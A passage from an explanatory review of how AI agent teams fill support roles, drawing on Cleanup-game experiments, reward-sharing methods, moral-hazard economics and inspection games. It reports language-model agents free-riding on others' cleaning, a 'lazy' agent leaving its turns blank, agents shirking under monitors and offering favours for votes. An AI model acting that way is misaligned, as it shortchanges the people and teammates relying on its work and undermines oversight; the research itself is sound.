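Paliskara and colleagues also observed agents being too considerate. In a fully booked clinic, an urgent patient's agent had to move another patient's routine appointment and find that patient a new time. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent deadline, they had often booked their own patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Instructions that included a rule against this raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

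A short game that predicts which models will work well in such teams would be useful, but none of these experiments tested this directly by putting the same version of a model through both a game and a workflow. A simple measure of generosity may not be enough. The teams lost value because agents did nothing, did not know what mattered to other users, or were reluctant to inconvenience anyone, and the number of tokens an agent gives away doesn't measure any of these problems.

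Behaviour in one game doesn't reliably predict behaviour in another. Qwen3-235B kept every promise in the three-player volunteer's dilemma but broke nearly all its promises to contribute to a public good. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies held up best in the public goods game, but large groups of them managed a shared resource badly, even when every strategy was group-minded. An operator who wants to know whether ten agents will review each other's code would probably learn more from running them in a copy of the repository, once with individual ticket counts in the prompt and once without, than from these games.

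## Does changing what agents are trained to maximise fill support roles?

A developer who wants learning agents to review code could train them to maximise something other than the number of tickets they close themselves. Since 2018, researchers have tried several alternatives to purely individual rewards, mostly in a small video game called Cleanup.

### The Cleanup game

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, describe a game in which five agents move around a map with an apple field in one part and a river in another. The rules are as follows:

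1. An agent earns +1 for each apple it eats, and nothing else earns a reward.
2. At each time step, there is a 50% chance that new waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it.
3. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches that level.
4. An agent at the river can clear waste with a cleaning beam. This pays nothing, and the agent can't pick apples while it is there.
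5. Each round begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans.

Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from its target.

The clean river is a public good, and cleaning it is a support role. When Hughes and colleagues trained each agent only on its own rewards, the groups failed to reach a good outcome, as the free-rider argument predicts. This is the clearest case of an unfilled support role in AI agents. But these agents were selfish by design, so the result can't show whether agents trained in other ways are selfish too.

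Hughes and colleagues also checked that the game sets individual and group interests against each other. They trained some agents that could not clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Groups of cooperators did better than groups of free-riders, but a free-rider among cooperators did best. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same pattern when people played.

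Selfish agents should nevertheless do some cleaning. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in its version of the game, a lone cooperator among free-riders earned more than a free-rider in a group with no cooperators. An agent therefore gains by cleaning if nobody else will, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If the original game has the same property, part of the failure to clean must come from how agents learn. An agent that clears waste gets no immediate reward, and the apples appear later, in another part of the map, where any agent can take them. An agent learning by trial and error can easily miss the connection between cleaning and apples.

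### Language models in Cleanup

Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in teams of five copies. They made the game harder by requiring agents to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Each team played five rounds of 400 steps on the same map, and each agent wrote itself a short list of lessons between rounds. The agents could not communicate or see each other's scores. The researchers told each agent in its prompt that only the apples it ate would count, but also that cleaning the river helped everyone.

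To measure how widely each team shared the cleaning, the researchers calculated an "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σs², where s is each agent's share of the waste cleared. The number is 2 if two agents each do half the cleaning, and about 1.2 if one does 90% and the other 10%. For nearly every model, it fell from round to round.

A fall could mean that agents had specialised, which is often efficient, so Guo and colleagues also compared total cleaning in the second and fifth rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high, and their scores held steady or rose. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which looks like free-riding.

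The agents' notes suggest how this happened. In one team, a GPT-6-Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, and decided to keep relying on the others. Another copy in the same team had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten none. Guo and colleagues think the agents may have overlooked how much the cleaning contributed to their success, because they saw only their own apples.

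In a mixed team with one agent from each of five models, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The team ate more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude Opus 5.5 team, but the Claude agent itself earned far less than it had in a team of copies of itself. One willing agent was enough to keep the river productive, and its teammates took most of the benefit. These results come from only three maps, and scoring each agent only on its own apples may have encouraged some of the selfishness.

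These models changed their behaviour by reading their own notes, without any training in the game. The remedies below instead change the reward an agent learns from.

### Guilt and envy

The remedy that Hughes and colleagues tried was inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards. They took the formula from behavioural economics. For agent i in a group of N:

adjusted reward = own reward − α/(N−1) × (total amount by which others are ahead) − β/(N−1) × (total amount by which agent i is ahead)

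The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Agents eat apples at different moments, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. With β = 0.05, the value that worked best, an agent whose total is 8 higher than that of each of the four other agents loses 0.4 reward at every step while the gap lasts.

In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more than selfish agents did. An agent that is far ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning creates apples for others to eat. The guilt penalty also arrives while the agent is free-riding, long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. This supports the idea that selfish agents fail partly because the consequences of neglect come too late to learn from.

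Envy did not help. A cleaner usually earns less reward than the agents picking apples, so envy gives it another reason to stop cleaning. The cleaner may fine the pickers, but that does not make cleaning more attractive.

The results were different in a second game, Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten nearby. There, one envious agent out of five could protect the apples by fining the agents that took too many. Envy in effect produced a monitor, although the group lost much of its reward to fines. Guilt helped little in Harvest. A developer therefore needs to know whether a group lacks contributions or restraint before choosing between guilt and envy.

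Guilt works only if most of the group has it, because selfish agents can exploit guilty ones. One developer could train all ten repository agents to have guilt. But if the agents had separate owners, each owner would prefer that the other owners' agents have it.

### Sharing rewards

Reward sharing gives an agent part of other agents' rewards, so that it benefits from helping them. It is hard to decide how much to share and with whom. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), agents learn this themselves. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward and dividing the rest among the others. It then tries a slightly different division for a random stretch of training. If its return falls during that stretch, it shifts its division in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves the division alone. The shares always add up to 100%, so agents redistribute rewards without creating any.

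In five-player Cleanup, D3C raised both the group's total reward and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. The agents took turns cleaning and picking apples, and in the three runs that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, every agent finished with a positive total. Training all five agents on the group's total instead always produced two permanent cleaners and three agents that ate the apples.

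Permanent cleaners are no problem for a single operator, since it doesn't matter which agent gets the apples. Separate owners would probably prefer turn-taking, because an owner has little reason to enter an agent that earns nothing. But D3C requires agents to broadcast their rewards to one another, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* that developers may not want to reveal this information. Their method also has agents learn what proportion of their rewards to give away, then uses the pattern of sharing to define each agent's role. They report that it produces a stable division of labour.

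### Agents that learn to pay each other

An agent that picks apples could get more of them by rewarding another agent for cleaning. The obvious way to allow this is to add a "give reward" action to the game, but ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering its use. Giving reward immediately reduces the giver's own reward, while the benefit may come only after many rounds of further training, once the recipient has changed its behaviour.

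Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed a method called LIO to deal with this delay. Each agent learns a payment rule as well as a way of playing:

1. The agents play, and each pays the others according to its current rule.
2. The recipients learn from their own rewards plus the payments.
3. The agents play again with their updated behaviour.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment rule in whatever direction would have increased its own apples, after subtracting the cost of the payments.

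When two agents played on small maps, one became a full-time cleaner, and the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined score was close to that of agents that a central program had trained to maximise the joint reward.

The test was fairly easy, however, and Gemp and colleagues call it a "very restricted version" of Cleanup. Even agents without LIO's payment rules learned to clean, but they did worse because both then competed for the apples, so LIO's gain came mainly from better specialisation. Two-player games also leave out an important problem, because a lone picker gets nearly all the benefit of any cleaning it pays for, whereas with four pickers payment itself becomes a public good. LIO did scale to five agents in a simpler game, in which three had to pull a lever at a small loss so that the other two could leave through a door and collect a reward.

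The payment rule could also become less accurate over time. Late in training, a picker started paying for shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest that the picker had "forgotten" the difference because its partner no longer missed. In the repository, an agent with such a rule might pay others for approving work they had not read.

Gemp and colleagues object that LIO does not specify the source of the rewards agents give each other. That matters little when one developer trains all the agents, because a reward in training is only a number. Agents with separate owners would have to supply these rewards from their own resources. LIO also works by changing what the recipient learns, so its success does not show whether a bonus would motivate an agent that has already finished training.

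### Sharing everything can produce too much support

Rewarding every agent for the group's total is not always the best solution. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) tested this approach in a version of Cleanup with six agents in three teams of two. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights, adding up to 1, on its own reward, its team's average and the whole group's average. The study ran each of 21 credos eight times. Agents with all the weight on their own reward did worst, as expected, but agents with all the weight on the group's average were far from the best.

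| Weight on own reward | Weight on team | Weight on group | Typical division of labour | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | 299.4 |

Fully shared rewards led to over-provision of cleaning, with four agents cleaning and too few left to pick the apples. Adding a little self-interest moved two of the cleaners to the apple field and raised the average reward by 33%.

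Under the fully shared reward, all six agents would have earned more if two of the four cleaners had switched to picking apples, but they had little prompting to discover this. Under full sharing, an apple is worth a sixth of a point to every agent, whoever eats it, and a cleaner already receives a sixth of a large harvest. When each agent's own reward has a weight of 0.2, an apple is worth 0.33 points (0.2 + 0.8/6) to the agent that eats it and 0.13 to each of the others. The first few apples a cleaner happens to pick then produce a noticeably stronger signal.

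The typical divisions of labour in the table did not appear in every run. In the run that Radke and colleagues show for the 0.2 and 0.8 mixture, four pickers ate about 600 apples each, which would average about 400 across six agents. The average over eight runs was 305.5, so other runs must have gone considerably worse. Full sharing doesn't always lead to over-provision either. In the five-agent experiment of Gemp and colleagues, it produced two cleaners, the same number that guilt produced in groups of that size.

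The best mixture also depends on the work. In the repository example, the reviewer loses 2 tickets in the first round of review, but the average across all ten agents rises by 0.7. An agent that gives weight w to its own tickets and 1 − w to the average will find this round worthwhile only if 0.7 × (1 − w) is more than 2 × w, so w must be below about 26%. In the second round, the reviewer loses 2.4 tickets and the average rises by 0.3, so w must be below about 11%. Agents with the 20% self-interest that did so well in Cleanup would therefore stop after one round, although the group would benefit from two.

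*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) found a related problem using a very different method. Gallego asked language models to write a single program to control all ten agents in Cleanup, and to revise it three times after seeing the results. The models' goal was to maximise the average reward per agent. In this version, an agent lost 1 point for each cleaning shot, so excessive cleaning directly reduced the total reward.

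A low average could mean that there were too few cleaners or too many, an ambiguity Gallego calls feedback aliasing. In some trials, the models therefore also received other measures, including how equal the rewards were and how late in the game agents were still collecting them. Apples run out early when there is too little cleaning, and rewards become unequal when there is too much, because others eat the apples that the cleaners' work makes possible.

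With these additional measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned 2.75 points per time step, compared with 1.79 when it was given only the average reward, a gain of 54%. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. The better programs added cleaners as pollution rose, while those written from the average alone set the number in advance. Each condition had only three independent runs and their results overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the goal was the same in both conditions, which suggests that agents can provide the wrong amount of support even with the right reward.

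### Credit assignment and the difference reward

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a joint result. A fully shared reward leaves this to the learning process. If the repository team closes 80 tickets one day and 95 the next, every agent's reward rises, including that of an agent that did nothing on either day.

One solution is the difference reward:

difference reward = group result with the agent − group result without it

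Suppose five agents play a simplified version of Cleanup that needs only one cleaner. The group result is 60 if anyone cleans and 0 otherwise. The remaining agents can always pick all the apples, so losing one picker does not change the result.

| Agents cleaning | Group result | Shared reward, every agent | Difference reward, each cleaner | Difference reward, each non-cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
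| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If one agent cleans, the group would get nothing without that agent, so its difference reward is 60 − 0 = 60. Each of the other four gets 60 − 60 = 0. If two agents clean, removing either one leaves the result at 60, so both get 0. Under the shared reward, all five agents get 60 in both cases, so the second cleaner gets no signal that its work was unnecessary.

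The difference reward does not change which action is best for an agent. Suppose each of the other four agents cleans 20% of the time, so 41% of the time none of them does. With the shared reward, an agent gets 60 if it cleans and about 35 on average if it doesn't. With the difference reward, it gets about 25 if it cleans and 0 if it doesn't. Cleaning adds about 25 either way. The advantage of the difference reward is that it is less noisy. In a large project, most of the variation in the total comes from other agents' work, and subtracting what the total would have been without the agent removes much of that variation.

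In the example, the difference reward gives a second cleaner 0, and would penalise it only if the group lost apples that it could have picked instead. Since both cleaners receive 0, they may also stop at the same time and leave the river to fill up. Similarly, if two reviewers independently catch the same fault, neither gets credit, although a second reviewer is valuable whenever the first might have missed something.

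The calculation requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. In a game, a researcher can rerun the simulation without it. To do the same for the repository, the operator would have to run the project ten more times, leaving out a different agent each time, and differences between the runs might be due to chance.

### The lazy agent problem

Even when agents share their entire reward, one of them may learn to do almost nothing. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and it resembles what psychologists call social loafing in people. Hughes and colleagues cited it in 2018 as a reason not to train Cleanup agents simply on the group's reward.

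*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in language models trained to solve mathematics problems together. The paper studied an existing system, ReMA, in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work while a "reasoning" agent carries it out. The two agents take turns and run on the same model with different prompts. They receive one reward based on the final answer, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

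Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to everything the agent had written in one turn and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and the agent often left its turns blank or copied what the other agent had written. The agent appointed to plan and monitor did nearly all the work. After training, the pair's accuracy on one set of problems was 74.4%, slightly below the 75.0% before training.

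Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training formula. To avoid favouring long conversations, it divides each conversation's contribution to learning by its number of turns. If one correct solution takes two turns and another takes four, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so when they succeeded, they reinforced laziness more strongly than successful collaborations reinforced hard work.

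This explanation seems incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that short conversations also have an advantage when the answer is wrong, because they receive a smaller penalty. But their formula implies a larger penalty per turn for short failures, which should discourage laziness, so the overall bias would depend on the balance of successes and failures. They also found that removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

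Their full remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and also rewards turns that influence the next one. It averages each turn's estimated influence with that of similar turns in other conversations to make the estimate more reliable. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward when doing so helps. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024.

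| Model size | Single trained agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The original pair did worse than a single agent, while the improved pair did better. Training also became more stable, whereas ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps. With the smaller model, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9% when the division was restored, and to 45.3% when the influence reward was left out.

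Training reviewers with a reward for influence could cause problems. A misleading comment can influence the next step as much as a helpful one. And when a reviewer reads a change carefully and correctly finds nothing wrong, the author has nothing to alter, so the reviewer would get a higher reward by objecting to something.

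## Do payments, penalties and paid monitors fill the roles?

A developer who trains all the agents can change their rewards. Operators who buy finished agents, and owners whose agents share a repository, can only offer an agent something for reviewing or take something away for neglecting to review. Economists have studied such offers since the 1970s as a problem of moral hazard, which arises when one party wants effort from another but can't observe it.

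Their models assume that agents pursue payment. Language-model agents don't always do so, although o3's output did rise with the sharing bonus.

### Splitting what a team earns

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed teams whose members share their joint output. Suppose five agents produce an output equal to their total effort, and an agent supplying effort e bears a cost of e²/2. If they split the output equally, each agent keeps only a fifth of what its extra effort adds. Its marginal cost of effort is e, so it stops at e = 0.2. The group would do best if every agent continued to e = 1.

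Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem. To work efficiently, each agent would have to keep all of any extra output it produced, so the five agents' shares of one extra unit would have to add up to 5. That would violate the budget balance condition, which Border describes in *Moral hazard in teams* as requiring the members' shares to always add up to the output. Holmstrom concluded that a team needs an outsider to run a scheme that breaks this condition.

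For example, an outsider could pay each agent 1 if output reaches 5, and otherwise pay nothing and keep the output. If all five agents supply an effort of 1, an agent that reduces its effort loses its payment of 1 and saves at most 0.5. But the scheme has other equilibria.

| Scheme | Effort | Output | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Five agents at 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
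| All or nothing, everyone works | Five agents at 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All or nothing, one free-rider | Four agents at 1.25, one at 0 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| All or nothing, nobody works | Five agents at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, each of the four workers still gains by making up for the fifth, because a worker that stopped would lose a payment of 1 and save only 0.78. A group penalty can therefore raise output without removing the free-rider. The outsider also profits if the team narrowly misses its target, so the agents have to trust the outsider not to sabotage them. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such schemes do not generally achieve efficient effort when agents dislike risk.

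These difficulties matter less to a single developer, who can credit each of the five agents with the team's entire output, as in Cleanup with fully shared rewards. Separate owners who pay each other in money or computing time can't do this.

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had proposed a different solution in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). One member specialises in monitoring the others, pays them agreed amounts and keeps the rest. In the five-agent example, each worker would accept 0.68 for an effort of 1, which covers the effort's cost of 0.5 and the 0.18 the worker would have netted under the equal split. The workers together receive 3.4 of the output of 5, and the monitor keeps 1.6.

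That 1.6 equals what watching adds to the surplus, so the monitor gains by watching whenever the group gains from it, and nobody needs to monitor the monitor. If the monitor instead got an equal sixth of the gain, it would not watch if doing so cost it more than 0.27. But with AI agents, the remainder would presumably go to the monitoring agent's owner, who would still have to make sure the agent was watching carefully.

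A team may need very little monitoring. Miller (1997) proved that if one partner can see what at least one other partner does and reports on it, a team can reach efficient effort while dividing its whole output among the partners. The result assumes that output depends only on the partners' actions. In a repository, output also depends on chance, since a careful reviewer can still miss a fault.

### Paying for help

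Most support work helps a particular teammate. *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) models agents who divide their effort between their own tasks and helping others, and a principal (the party that sets the pay) who decides how much to reward each. Itoh found that the principal should want either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork, not a little help from everyone.

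The repository example suggests one reason small bonuses for helping may be wasted. The table shows how a self-interested agent would respond to a bonus, measured in tickets, when the reviewer has net losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 tickets in successive rounds.

| Bonus per round of review | Rounds of review | Group total compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 to 2.4 | 1 | +7 |
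| 2.4 to 2.8 | 2 | +10 |
| Above 2.8 | 3 | +9 |

A bonus of 1.9 achieves nothing, and the best range of bonuses is only 0.4 tickets wide, so an operator who doesn't know how much review is worth can easily pay for too little or too much. Overpaying does less harm here, however, because the third round reduces the group's total by only one ticket.

The operator could also reduce the reward for closing tickets. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives, because a worker with several tasks moves effort towards the ones that pay. If an agent with ten hours is told to spend two of them on review, it has no reason to object under a fixed wage, but it loses money if each closed ticket earns a bonus.

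The bonus can therefore reduce the group's total even though it makes agents work harder at tickets. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and poorly measured tasks in another, so that an employer can reward the first strongly without drawing effort away from the second. For the repository, this means appointing separate reviewers and not scoring them on tickets. The design view supports the same arrangement for other reasons.

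A leaderboard that ranks the ten agents by tickets closed would probably make matters worse. According to Holmstrom, competition between agents is useful only for the information it provides. If a broken build slows everyone down, comparing an agent with the average helps the operator separate poor effort from bad luck. When the agents share no such luck, a ranking provides no information about effort and gives each agent a reason not to answer the others' questions.

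### What hidden effort costs

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that a supervising agent often can't see how its sub-agents work. A sub-agent has read things the supervisor hasn't, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. They illustrate the problem with a miner who finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 when working hard and 1/3 when shirking, and otherwise finds $500. The miner's utility is the square root of the wage, minus 10 if the miner works hard.

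Rauba and colleagues calculate that a $100 bonus for finding $2,000 worth of gold is enough to make the miner work hard, and that it raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. This seems to be a mistake, because the miner loses 10 units of utility by working hard even when the search fails. Hard work raises the chance of the bonus by only 1/3, so the bonus must be worth at least 30 units to make up for that loss, which takes $900. The employer would then make $900 on average, less than if it paid nothing and let the miner shirk.

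The corrected example supports monitoring more than bonuses. An employer who could see effort would pay $100 for it directly and make $1,400. Watching the miner is therefore worth up to $400, while paying for results alone isn't worthwhile. Results are also a poor guide to effort in review, since a careful review often finds nothing and a careless one sometimes finds a problem by luck.

### The inspection game

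The monitor may also shirk if watching takes effort. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. A worker gains g by shirking, but a worker that is caught forfeits that gain and pays a penalty P. The monitor spends effort k each time it looks and earns a bounty r for each catch.

At the game's equilibrium, the worker and the monitor both randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other with no preference between its two actions. There is no equilibrium in which both behave predictably. If the monitor always looks, the worker never shirks, so the monitor would rather stop looking. But if it never looks, the worker always shirks, and looking becomes worthwhile again.

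Suppose that the monitor looks with probability p. Shirking earns the worker g when nobody looks and loses it P when the monitor does, so the worker is indifferent when (1 − p) × g = p × P. If the worker shirks with probability q, looking earns the monitor q × r on average, which must equal k. Therefore:

- the monitor looks with probability g/(g + P)
- the worker shirks with probability k/r

The formula for shirking does not include the penalty. The table shows the results when an agent gains 3 tickets by skipping tests and the monitor loses 1 ticket by inspecting.

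| Penalty | Bounty | Work inspected | Work shirked | Shirking that goes undetected, as a share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 27 | 5 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 9 | 10 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |

Tripling the penalty does not change the rate of shirking, but the monitor looks less often, so more faults get through. Doubling the bounty halves shirking, because the monitor would look every time if shirking stayed at 20%. Shirking never reaches zero, however large the bounty, because a monitor paid only for catches has no reason to look once faults become rarer than k/r.

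An operator can avoid this trap, and make harsher penalties deter shirking, by fixing the inspection rate in advance. If software sends a random 25% of changes for inspection whatever the monitor would prefer, any penalty above 9 stops a self-interested worker from shirking. Low inspection rates still require very large penalties. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggested random audits of 1–5% of records, for which the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the gain from cheating at 1% and more than 19 times at 5%.

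Software can force a monitor to open a file but can't make it read carefully. One remedy is for the operator to plant known faults and pay the monitor for finding those too. If a fifth of the changes contain a planted fault, a monitor with a bounty of 5 and a cost of 1 still has a reason to look even when the workers behave perfectly. The operator also learns how many faults the monitor misses. But the planted faults use up inspection time, and the operator has to make sure none reaches the finished program.

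### Training a solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training. A solver answers a problem, and an auditor can flag the answer for a fuller check. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards.

Their auditor also pays a penalty, f, for flagging a sound answer. At equilibrium, the solver misbehaves with probability (k + f)/(r + f), where k is the audit cost and r is the bounty. With a bounty of 5 and an audit cost of 1, a false-alarm penalty of 3 raises misbehaviour from 20% to 50%, because the auditor becomes reluctant to flag anything. Without the penalty, an auditor that can flag at little cost will report almost any answer that might be wrong. An operator who pays for flags therefore has to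 accept either wasted checks or missed faults.

Agarwal and colleagues found that learning agents will not generally settle at this equilibrium. They therefore had a controller switch among eight sets of rewards during training, based on how well each had worked. They tested the method by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer, and the other could submit a single test that it predicted the program would fail.

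With the controller, the share of all problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended at about 60% under two sets of fixed rewards and at 62.2% when the solver trained without an auditor. The controller's other options were based on one of those fixed sets, so having an auditor with sensible-looking rewards was not enough to produce the drop.

On 400 problems from a different test, the solver submitted wrong programs for 56.75%, compared with 84% after training with a simple fixed reward for correctness. But it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. By the researchers' own scoring, which gives a small credit for declining, it did worse than the untrained model. Each version was trained only once.

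The experiment provides good evidence that the choice of rewards matters, but weaker evidence about whether rewards fill a monitoring role. Its main results concern the solver's error rate, which can fall because the solver declines hard problems, even if the auditor catches no more faults. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that several auditors could leave the work to one another or copy one another's false alarms. They suggest paying only for complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, but say it may be hard to tell which ones do.

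### How many agents to supervise

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) considers a designer who chooses a team's size and rewards. The designer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort, which gets noisier as the team grows. Agents dislike unpredictable pay, so they demand compensation for the noise.

If the team's size is fixed, the designer weakens the agents' bonuses when measurement is noisier. If the designer can also change the team's size, it is often better to keep the bonuses the same and use fewer agents. For example, when the variance of the noise grows with the square of the team's size, each agent's best bonus is half the value of the team's output, however noisy the measure is. If the noise variance at every size becomes four times as large, the designer should halve the number of agents.

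A team of ten would then earn bonuses worth five times its output. The designer recovers most of this by making the fixed part of the pay negative, so each agent in effect pays a fee to join. A single operator could do this with ledger entries. Separate owners would have to pay in advance for their agents to take part and trust the designer to pay the bonuses.

Ray then adds a supervisor that can spend resources to make the measurement more accurate. The supervisor's pay also depends on the team's measured output, and it monitors only to make that pay more predictable. If the agents and the supervisor were indifferent to risk, the supervisor wouldn't monitor. This wouldn't be under-provision in the model, because nobody would mind random errors in the measurement.

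It is unclear whether AI agents dislike risk in this way. Ray suggests that an agent might, because a run of low payoffs could exhaust its budget and shut it down. The supervisor in the model also doesn't catch wrongdoing or correct mistakes, which are the main purposes of review in a repository. The advice on team size may therefore be more useful than the account of why a supervisor would work. When measurements are noisier, the designer shrinks the team and weakens the supervisor's bonus, since a smaller team needs less supervision.

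### Elected managers with the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a manager could make language-model agents contribute to a public good. Five agents, each told to maximise its own earnings, played 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the pot paid 0.32 tokens to each agent.

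In some versions, one agent was the manager. Only the manager could see how much each agent gave, and each round it could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target's earnings, and each token spent on a reward added three.

An agent that keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 13.6 more than if it had contributed them, so a fine large enough to deter this costs the manager about 5 tokens. The budget covers two such fines per round. If a fine makes a free-rider contribute fully from then on, the manager gains 6.4 tokens per round. Even a selfish manager therefore has a reason to punish, except near the end of the game.

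Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% when a manager could punish it. However, agents could also send messages in the runs with a manager, and messages alone had nearly the same effect. The table shows results for the two models that cooperated least on their own, in groups of identical copies. An agent counted as cooperating if it gave anything.

| Conditions | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
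|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager | 16% | 0% |
| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

In two runs without messages or a manager, Grok scored 16% and 4.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% and 55.5%. Each condition had five trials, and the researchers give no estimate of random variation. Grok's 5-point gain with a manager could easily be chance.

Groups that mixed different models provide a better test, because their agents could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99–100% in all six mixes. Without one, it was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixes that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the sixth. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, these two had almost stopped contributing by the last round. But a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5%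 without a manager. A manager thus seems to help mainly when a group has more than one likely free-rider.

Good contributors were not always good managers. GPT-4o contributed reliably as a worker but rarely used its powers as a manager, and ranked fifth of the six models in that role. Grok was among the best managers, and achieved this mostly by punishing without comment. Operators who want a monitor should test candidates in that role, because a record of cooperation is a poor guide to whether an agent will enforce rules.

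Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round led agents to send more private messages offering favours for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made such offers only when the job was paid. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), and Claude's from 20 to 23.8. GPT-4o made none in either case. The experiment can't show whether a salary is needed to fill the role, because the rules always produced a manager.

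Elections did little to discipline managers. Groups of identical models re-elected the first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48. Challengers usually split the opposing vote. If an operator leaves it to the other nine agents to replace a lazy reviewer, they may be slow to do so.

### Reviewing as the price of publishing

A group can also make reviewing a condition of benefiting from other agents' reviews. Törnberg proposes an evaluate-to-publish system for journals in which AI agents write the papers. Operators earn credits when their agents do adequate reviews or editorial work. Submitting a paper uses credits in proportion to the evaluation it will need.

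In the repository, an agent might have to review one change for every change it submits. Review would then keep up with the amount of code, however fast the agents wrote it. No outsider would have to fund the scheme, because the agents would review each other's changes in exchange. The scheme also works between agents with different owners, if the owners agree on the rules and one of them, or a neutral party, keeps the accounts.

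The difficulty is deciding which reviews are adequate. Checking a sample of them adds little work, even if the checks are themselves checked. If each paper needs three reviews and somebody checks one review in ten, then one in ten of those checks, and so on, the total is 3.33 pieces of work per paper. But by the reasoning of the inspection game, a one-in-ten check deters a careless reviewer only if the penalty is more than nine times what carelessness saves, so cancelling the credit for one bad review would be far too small a penalty.

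Credits can also keep out newcomers, who start with none. To keep reviews independent, Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. Törnberg runs a journal with such rules, MoltJournal, but reports no results from it. Törnberg also proposes comparing compulsory with voluntary reviewing, which would show whether the credits produce more good reviews or just more reviews.

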